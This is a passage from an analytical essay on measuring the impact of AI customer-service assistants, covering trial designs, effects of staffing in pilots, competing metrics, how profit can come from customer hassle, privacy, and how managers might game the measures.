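Statisticians call this interference, and it arises wherever people or things share a queue. APNIC's *Reducing bias of networking A/B tests* (2022) describes it in computer networks, where a new method of sending data can lengthen the queue for ordinary traffic on the same link. Fang and colleagues considered a related risk in their sales experiments and judged it small, partly because less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers received the AI. A small trial protects the comparison group, but it can't show what the queue would be like if everybody had the assistant.

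### Assigning sites or weeks

One remedy is to assign whole sites. A company with 12 call centres, each with its own staff and callers, could introduce the assistant at six of them, or at all 12 in a random order. Shorter queues at one site then don't affect the others. But the comparison rests on only 12 sites, however many customers they serve, so one strike or local flood can distort it.

NHS 111 Online is a website that asks about symptoms and advises people where to go. It began with four pilots in 2017 and expanded quickly to the rest of England in 2018. In *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111*, Simpson, Jacques and colleagues (2022) examined 18 areas and found little effect on the NHS 111 helpline. For every 1,000 online contacts in a month, assessed calls were about 1% higher, with an uncertainty range from just below zero to 3%. Recommendations to call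 an ambulance, counting both services, rose by about 7%.

The website expanded so quickly that no areas were left without it for comparison, so Simpson and colleagues couldn't tell how much of any change would have happened anyway. The areas didn't all start on the same day, so choosing their order at random and leaving longer gaps between them would have caused some delay but produced much stronger evidence.

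A company with only one site can turn the assistant on for everyone in some periods and off in others. This is called a switchback experiment, and ride-hailing and delivery companies use it widely. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) uses relationships within a queue to get estimates that can be considerably more accurate than a plain comparison of "on" and "off" periods. For example, if staff work at a steady rate whenever somebody is waiting, the number of people they serve depends only on how often they are idle. The paper also shows that a model of the queue can correct the results of a trial that assigns customers individually. The model covers small price changes in a queue with one server, so a call centre would have to adapt it.

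Choosing how long to keep the assistant on or off in each period is difficult. A call queue may clear overnight, so alternating days could work for measuring waits. But a customer who gets a wrong answer from the assistant on Monday may call on Thursday, when it is off, and the test would then attribute her call to the old service. Periods of several weeks reduce this problem but leave few periods to compare. A sensible compromise is to run two tests, one that assigns individual customers to the assistant or the old service to measure repeat contacts and unsolved problems, and another that alternates days to measure waiting times.

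### When a good pilot fails at scale

A pilot can mislead even with a perfect comparison group if its staffing is unrealistic. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies programmes in which people sometimes need help from a limited number of staff. Its main example is a Kenyan service that reminds tuberculosis patients to take their medicine and has a person contact those who stop. The same programme looks effective when it has enough staff to help patients at once, but weak when it has so few that patients have to wait.

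The usual advice to recruit more participants can backfire. Boutilier and colleagues show that, with a fixed number of staff, a trial becomes better at detecting an effect as it grows, but only up to a point. After that it becomes worse, because delays shrink the effect. They cite a programme for heart attack patients that showed no overall benefit, although a later analysis found that patients who got help quickly were more likely to resume taking their medicine.

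An assistant that hands customers to humans works the same way. In a pilot with 200 customers and three keen specialists, each handoff might reach a person in seconds. After launch, a handoff might take 20 minutes, and more customers would give up. Boutilier and colleagues recommend that trials report service levels alongside results. For an assistant, this means reporting at least how many staff were available and how long customers waited after a handoff.

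### Rival measures of success

Many managers would prefer one familiar number to three entries. The worked example shows what some of the candidates would tell them.

| Measure | Before | After | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all problems solved | 100% | 90% | Ignores the time it took |
| First-contact resolution | 75% | 62.5% | Penalises problems that need two contacts |
| First-contact resolution, if silence counts as success | 75% | 72.5% | Counts people who give up |
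| Contacts per solved problem | 1.3 | 1.9 | Treats a short chat like a long call |
| Human-time account | 10.7 staff and 16.0 customer minutes, none unsolved | 8.7 staff and 17.8 customer minutes, 1,000 unsolved | Expensive to collect |

The resolution rate is the best measure for a contract with a supplier, if both sides agree on the test. It measures whether the product works, but not whether customers struggled to get an answer.

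First-contact resolution is the share of problems settled in one contact. The table treats a handoff as part of the same contact. The measure rewards staff who take the time to finish a job, but some problems properly need two contacts, such as a benefits interview that reveals a missing document. If the company also assumes that people who don't get back in touch had their problems solved, the figure falls by only 2.5 points, and 1,000 abandoned problems go undetected.

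Customer outcomes belong beside the time figures, as the test of whether a problem counts as solved. The company would check whether the refund arrived, the patient reached the right clinic or the taxpayer paid the right amount. The service exists to produce these outcomes, but they can take months, depend on much besides the assistant, and don't show how much effort went into them.

The case for measuring profit is that it expresses trade-offs in money and includes benefits that a count of minutes would miss. Fang and colleagues estimate that four uses of AI were worth about $5 a year per customer to the retailer, mostly because more people bought something, and neither product returns nor customer ratings got worse. Costs also need to be subtracted properly. In the lender's experiment, Choi and colleagues found that accounting for wages narrowed the gap between the AI and human callers,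 but the AI still earned the lender less, except on small debts, where it did about as well.

But a company can also profit from hassle, as in the earlier example of tiered complaints. Profit is therefore a poor measure for an assistant that handles complaints, though it is a reasonable one for a sales assistant. At £20 an hour, the staff time saved in the worked example is worth about £9,400. If the company owed £80 to each of the 1,000 people who gave up, it would also keep £80,000, so about 90% of its gain would come from not paying customers what it owed them. The retailer's experiments include a milder case, an AI that helped sellers contest customers' requests to reverse a payment. It raised the sellers' success rate by 15%, at the expense of any customer who was in the right.

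### Measuring in order to learn

Seddon would object to most of these measures if a manager used them as targets. He thinks managers pay too much attention to activity, such as calls per hour, when the cost of a service depends on how many transactions a customer needs to get it. The company in the example got worse on that measure, going from 1.3 contacts per solved problem to 1.9, with each assistant session and each staffed contact counted as one contact.

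He also wants the people who do the work to have the data. His example is engineers who repair phone and power lines. Managers had rewarded them for completing more jobs, so they had little reason to prevent faults. He writes that faults fell by about 40% when engineers became responsible for an area and received all of its fault reports. He gives no source for the figure, but the incentive is plausible. With an assistant, this would mean sending failed chats to the people who can change the refund process, not only to those who edit the assistant's replies.

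Seddon is right that a monthly target would ruin the account. But a company eventually has to decide whether to keep paying for the assistant, and it can't do that by reading transcripts alone. Seddon accepts failure demand as a temporary measure when something important is changing, and introducing an assistant clearly qualifies. A company could run the full account for a few months at launch and after each major upgrade, with small audits in between, and not tie anyone's bonus to the results.

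### Cost, privacy, attribution and gaming

Timing everything would be expensive, but a company can get most of the full account from samples and existing logs. The experiment needs more people, a little over 7,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repeat rate from 25% to 23%. The company in the example would reach that in about six weeks. A company with 500 problems a month would not, and would do better to phone 50 silent customers and read their chats.

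Following people across channels means collecting more information about them, but the measurements need very little, mainly who contacted the company, when, and whether the problem was solved. Fang and colleagues measured a chatbot's effect on sales without seeing its conversations, which the retailer withheld to protect customers' privacy. Pilbery and colleagues used records without names and had approval to do so without asking each patient. A retailer should probably tell customers in advance that it may check whether their problem was solved, and let them refuse. Refusals make the results less certain, but that seems acceptable.

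It can also be unclear what caused an improvement. If a company launches an assistant, rewrites its help pages and hires 20 people in the same month, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Randomly assigning who gets the assistant can isolate its effect, as long as both groups get the new pages and staff. To measure the effects of individual parts of the assistant, such as better answers and quicker handoffs, the company would also have to vary those separately.

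Gaming is the hardest objection to answer fully. Three entries are harder to manipulate than one, since turning customers away cuts staff time but raises the number of unsolved problems. But the entries can still be manipulated through the definition of a problem. If the manager in the example counted 1,000 of the refund queries as two problems each, "where is it?" and "why is it less than I expected?", the assistant would appear to have solved 10,000 problems instead of 9,000, and staff minutes per solved problem would drop from 8.7 to 7.8. It helps to fix the definitions before the trial starts and to use an auditor whose pay from the supplier or manager doesn't depend on the results.
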